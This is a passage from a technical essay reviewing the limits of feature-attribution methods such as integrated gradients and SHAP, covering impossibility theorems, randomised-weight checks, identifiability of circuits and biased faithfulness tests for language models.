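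The general proof follows the same pattern. It starts with any score and any behaviour of the function near the actual value, such as rising, falling or flat. Straight pieces can then continue the function outside that neighbourhood so that its values at the baseline produce exactly that score. Linearity extends the argument from one feature to many. The proof assumes that the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood and that the class of models includes such functions. Large enough ReLU networks meet the second condition.

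A score is only a summary, so some pair of different models will always share it. Bilodeau and colleagues' point is that the pair can differ in exactly the respect the person is asking about. They express this with a yes-or-no test that sees only the scores. The test's detection rate is its lowest chance of answering yes for any model that has the behaviour, and its specificity is its lowest chance of answering no for any model that lacks it. A coin flip has 0.5 for both, and a test that always answers yes has 1 and 0. For complete and linear methods, the theorem gives

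detection rate + specificity ≤ 1

so no test based on the scores does better than these.

This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce the models it relies on, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical models. For models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that under a mild condition on the baseline, the score has the wrong sign for the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

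They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For individual features, they tested whether the scores could show if raising the value would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to random guessing on the images. The image test was hard because each feature was a single pixel.

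Researchers do use scores to answer practical questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

### Which questions about a hidden state are affected

The theorem is about input features, but the example also applies to a hidden unit because IG-activations treats the rest of the network as a function of the unit's activation. Unlike words, activations also vary continuously, as the proof assumes. The table gives the results for a unit with an activation of 1 and a baseline of 0.

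| | Output is h | Output is 3h − 2h² |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output when h falls to 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Change in output when h rises to 1.2 | +0.2 | −0.28 |
| IG score | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative at h = 1 | 1 | −1 |

The IG score of a single unit equals its patching effect, so it correctly predicts the effect of removing the unit (ablation). It doesn't predict the effect of strengthening the unit (steering), since the two cases have the same score but opposite results. The derivative correctly predicts whether a small increase in the activation will raise or lower the output. But multiplying the derivative by the activation gives −1 for the second unit, which wrongly implies that removing the unit would raise the output.

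The theorem means that IG isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that IG fails on any particular transformer, so the analyst has to check. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. For a model whose output can't change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on ten pixels under a watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. This makes it infeasible to search over all the coordinates of a hidden state, but testing a single direction at a few strengths takes only a few runs per prompt.

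### The dispute over completeness

The usual defence of IG is that it follows from reasonable axioms. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post by an AI safety organisation on the forum LessWrong, makes this case for hidden layers with five requirements:

- Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- The scores add up to the output.
- A unit that the output doesn't depend on scores zero.
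- The scores for a weighted sum of outputs are the weighted sum of the separate scores.
- If one rotates the axes so that the hidden state lies along one of them, that axis gets the whole score.

Only methods that integrate the gradient along a path from the baseline, or average over several such paths, satisfy the first four. The fifth selects the straight path. Suppose the baseline is zero and the state is (3, 4), which a suitable rotation turns into (5, 0). In the rotated coordinates, the straight path stays on the first axis. A curved path could pass through (2, 1) and give the second coordinate credit, even though that coordinate is zero at both ends.

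The fifth requirement addresses the residual stream's lack of a privileged basis, but it doesn't supply a meaningful one. In the discussion under the post, one of its defenders acknowledges that for a single input, the relevant direction is trivially the direction of the state itself. That would make every state its own feature, which the defender calls "clearly nonsense". Apollo Research therefore combines scores over a dataset by taking their root mean square, which keeps scores of opposite sign from cancelling, but the combined scores no longer satisfy the second requirement.

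Choosing a baseline is also a problem. Suppose a ReLU unit receives −1 on half of all inputs and 1 on the other half. Its average input is 0, and ReLU(0) = 0, but its average output is 0.5. So if each layer's baseline is its own average, scores computed layer by layer don't add up consistently. The post gives no principled way to choose a baseline.

A commenter on the post doubts that anyone needs completeness or that any sensible method could provide it, and sees no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. Someone replied, without confidence, that scores without some such limit hardly count as attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues' explanation of their theorem supports the commenter. Completeness fixes what the scores add up to, which is a different aim from predicting the effect of a change, and the baseline brings in the model's behaviour far from the case being explained.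 Completeness does suit someone who wants to divide an output into shares. Apollo Research had a similarly limited purpose, measuring how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact.

Agreement between methods can't settle the dispute either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the existing axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so two methods that share them may agree without being right.

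### Methods outside the theorem

IG is not always complete in practice. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested IG on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. As the input moves along the path from the baseline, the model switches blocks and the output jumps. Gradients don't capture these jumps. For example, if an output is 0 below some point and 1 above it, the derivative is 0 on both sides, so the IG score is 0 although the output has changed by 1.

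Over 60 questions, the sum of the scores differed from the actual change in output by a median of 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen kept the choice of blocks fixed along the path, the median gap fell steadily from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200.

Nguyen points out that the theorem doesn't cover IG on this model, since IG isn't complete there. But the lack of completeness doesn't make the scores any more informative about local behaviour. The scores did still rank tokens usefully. Removing tokens in order of their scores did better than removing them in random order for 91% of the output tokens tested, and adding them back in that order did better for 78%. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly correlated with how well the ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22), so checking completeness is a poor way to find out whether a ranking is useful.

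Matryoshka Attribution is exempt from the theorem, as Arora and colleagues argue, but only for the task it was trained on. A ranking trained to find which components preserve an answer is not guaranteed to predict what happens when one of them gets stronger.

### Correlated features

A result from 2026 concerns rankings that are supposed to hold for more than one training run. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to every model, stable across training runs and decisive about every pair of features. They call the last property completeness, but it has nothing to do with scores adding up. (They also summarise Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist. That is a mistake, as IG has both.)

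The proof takes four lines. Suppose a lender's data include income and the ratio of debt to income, which carry much of the same information. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces one that relies more on the ratio. A stable ranking must put the same feature first for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. A computer has checked the proof, which assumes only that such pairs of models exist.

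Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the scores, which reduces reversals to below 1%. Features that can stand in for each other then tie, so the ranking no longer orders them.

An auditor examining one deployed model can ignore this theorem, because a faithful ranking for a single model may well exist. The theorem matters to anyone who wants to know what models trained on certain data rely on. That question hardly makes sense for individual hidden units, since coordinate 312 in one training run has no counterpart in the next. Researchers can ask it about words, or about concepts they can locate in both models, but few people could afford to train a large language model 25 times to answer it.

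### Several explanations for one model

Several explanations can fit the same model equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations determine it uniquely, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that most common interpretability questions don't meet this standard. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested.

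The paper separates two causes. In underspecification, the observations are too few to choose between explanations, as when f and g share a score of 1. In overdetermination, the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient. The redundant pair from earlier, y = min(h₁ + h₂, 1) with both units at 1, is an example. A circuit with only h₁ reproduces the output, and so does one with only h₂. Both are perfectly faithful and neither could be smaller, so one analyst may report h₁ and another h₂.

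More data of the same kind won't show which circuit is right, but other interventions will reveal the structure. Removing each unit alone and then both together shows that either is enough. For underspecification, the paper recommends accepting only certain kinds of explanation. If several explanations remain, researchers should report all of them.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied the problem in networks that learned simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. It tried both common strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the activations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive studies of toy models find many incompatible explanations, and many circuits remain even when they are required to be both faithful and minimal in size.

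*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it supports good predictions or lets people control the model. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour doesn't need to find the one true circuit, but they do need to know about backups. An analyst who stopped at h₁ would expect removing it to be enough to switch off the behaviour.

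### Randomised weights

An easier check is whether a method gives an equally convincing explanation of a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two versions in 2018, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. One replaces the trained weights with random values, either one layer at a time or cumulatively. The other trains the network on shuffled labels. In both cases the attributions should change substantially. Two methods for explaining image classifiers, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, are well known for failing the first test.

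Although it is a serious problem if an attribution method fails a test of whether its scores depend on the model's weights, passing doesn't prove much. If one reversed the sign of every integrated gradients (IG) score, the new scores would depend on the weights just as much but would be wrong about every feature.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure the change. Cosine similarity can be misleading for maps in which all scores are positive. The maps (5, 6) and (6, 5) have a cosine of 0.98 although their rankings are opposite. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar result for an image classifier with a built-in explanation map. After full randomisation, the built-in map had a cosine of 0.963 with the original, but its ranking of image patches was negatively correlated with the original ranking. The top tenth of patches overlapped by 10.9%, about the level expected by chance. IG had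 the lowest cosine of the methods tested, at 0.628.

In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the result again depends on the choice of measure. The researchers randomised the last three layers of the image classifier VGG16 and compared the maps from a method called SplitLRP before and after. The similarity was 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures, which would be a clear failure, but 0.45 to 0.56 on a third.

High similarity can also occur when a method does use the weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that structure from the input and the scale of the activations are preserved when randomisation starts at the output end of the network. For example, input-times-gradient gives a black pixel a score of 0 in any network, so two maps of an image with a black border will always match there. The test can therefore detect a method that ignores the weights,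 but a difference of a few points between two methods means little.

For language models, a random network is most useful as a standard of comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a simple probe that predicted whether film reviews were positive, using the hidden states of a BERT model with random weights on 300 reviews. The probe did better than chance because even a random network passes on information about which words it received. A probe's accuracy on a trained model should therefore be compared with its accuracy on random models, instead of with chance. Twenty random networks are enough for a basic test, because the probability that the trained model would beat all of them by luck is 1/21, or just under 5%.

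SAEs need the same comparison. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and had a language model describe the features. The descriptions scored well enough to make the features look meaningful, although a random transformer is unlikely to compute anything interesting. The researchers conclude that a good average score for the descriptions is no evidence that SAEs find anything extra in trained models, though they don't rule out that SAEs do. This test goes further than the experiments with partly random dictionaries, in which the model being studied was trained.

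### People looking for spurious cues

A method can depend on the weights and still be useless to the person who reads its output. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations computed after training "may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation". A spurious correlation is a cue that happens to go with the right answer in the training data, like a hospital's watermark on X-rays of sick patients.

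People hope that attribution scores will draw attention to a cue nobody suspected. A person who already suspects a cue, such as the watermark, can cover it and see whether the prediction changes, without using attribution. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with captioned photos, people using saliency maps did no better than guessing, even with only two candidates to choose between.

These results are several years old, and Kim and colleagues studied image classifiers. Ratings like those Yu and colleagues collected for LACOAT can't replace such a test, because people may find an explanation helpful without being able to predict anything from it. Huang and Chan (2026) note in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that without large user studies, it is hard to know even whether heatmaps that colour most of the words serve people better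 than ones that colour only a few.

### Diagnosing real failures of language models

Attribution scores are harder to interpret for language models because a model's output becomes part of its input. Suppose a model invents a fact in a summary, and an analyst computes scores for the invented word. Most of the credit goes to the words the model wrote just before it, and little goes to the source document. The document may have influenced those earlier words, but the scores measure only contributions to the invented word, given everything before it. The analyst may therefore wrongly conclude that the document played no part.

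Nguyen measured this with IG on short answers to 120 questions. On average, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total absolute score, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, largely to the attention sink at the start. When Nguyen held the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt, nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. Replacing the logit with the log-probability of the same word changed the ranking by a similar amount. An analyst who wants to correct a prompt therefore needs different scores from one who wants to know why a word followed from the one before it.

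*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic recent test. They collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instruction following, tool use, mathematics and programming. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model toward a correct answer. They then used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits.

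Only about a fifth of the failures qualified, because many errors had no single token that would repair them. The share was 17% for tool use and 41% for mathematics. For every benchmark except mathematics, the heatmap over the input was enough to reveal a cause in most of the qualifying failures. The most common cause was that a relevant word had too little influence. In one case, the user had forbidden commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote one anyway. The word "commas" had no negative score for the comma in this model, but it did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

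When a model writes a comma after being told not to, the diagnosis that it gave the instruction too little weight is correct but nearly restates the failure. Masking the top-scored input tokens is a better test of the scores, and masking about two was usually enough to change the wrong prediction. Tan and colleagues suggest using this to decide which part of a prompt to rewrite.

When the heatmap gave no clue, the researchers traced scores through the hidden states. In one example, the model should have started its answer with a double angle bracket but wrote "First". The bracket's score rose from 6.7 to 14.0 at layer 16 and for a while exceeded the score for "First". Later layers added more to the score for "First", which finished 5.25 logits ahead. The trace shows which layers gave the wrong answer its lead, but it doesn't show what the hidden states at "First" represented, so an engineer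 still wouldn't know what to correct.

Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained after both steps. One model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and then gave 0 as the next digit instead of 1, an error that no word in the prompt is responsible for. Because Tan and colleagues had summed the scores over each hidden state, they suspect that explaining such errors would require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

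The researchers judged the explanations themselves, with two checking each finding, and worked from pairs of tokens that identified the error. A person who already knows the right answer can find a plausible explanation in many heatmaps. A harder test would be to introduce known causes in advance, mix in heatmaps with shuffled scores, and see whether readers can tell the real heatmaps from the shuffled ones.

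### Tests that remove different amounts of text

Many comparisons of attribution methods avoid human judges by removing words and measuring the effect. Huang and Chan found bias in one widely used test of this kind, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and replaces the others with zeros. A method does better on this test the closer the model's predictions stay to the original ones.

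Suppose a text has ten words, of which two matter. One method gives all ten a score of 0.8, so the test keeps eight words on average. Another gives 1 to the two important words and 0 to the rest, so the test keeps only those two. The first method may well do better on the test, although its scores don't distinguish between the words. The table shows some of Huang and Chan's results for film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Grad-ELLM is their own method, and higher numbers are better.

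| Method | Words kept on average | Score on the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Input-times-gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which kept the second-largest number of words. Without the random baseline, a reader might have concluded that Grad-ELLM was far better than IG.

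The correction raises all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same number of words on average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 keep an average of 1.4 words. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, which keep an average of about one word, and doesn't change their order. Huang and Chan repeated this for 19 target levels, from 5% to 95% of the words, and took the area under the resulting curve.

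With this correction, random scores came last in both models tested, averaged over five datasets. Random scores got 0.427 against 0.504 for IG in one model, and 0.365 against 0.458 in the other. So the methods' scores do contain information about which words are sufficient for the prediction.

The results were worse for a companion test, which removes the high-scoring words and rates a method higher when the prediction changes more. In one model, random scores did better than three of the eight methods. In the other, they did better than saliency and input-times-gradient and tied with IG. Grad-ELLM had the best average in both models. But the first model's average is dominated by one question-answering dataset whose values are much larger than the others, so the exact order of methods for that model is not very reliable.

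Most methods also beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words, which is disappointing for someone who wants to know the few words that matter most. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the model can't do the task without more context. Even with the correction, replacing words with zeros produces inputs unlike anything in the model's training.

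The same bias can affect tests on hidden states that keep or remove units in proportion to their scores. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark avoids it by keeping a fixed number of components. But it counts a whole MLP block and a single attention head as one component each, so two circuits with the same number of components can retain very different amounts of the model.
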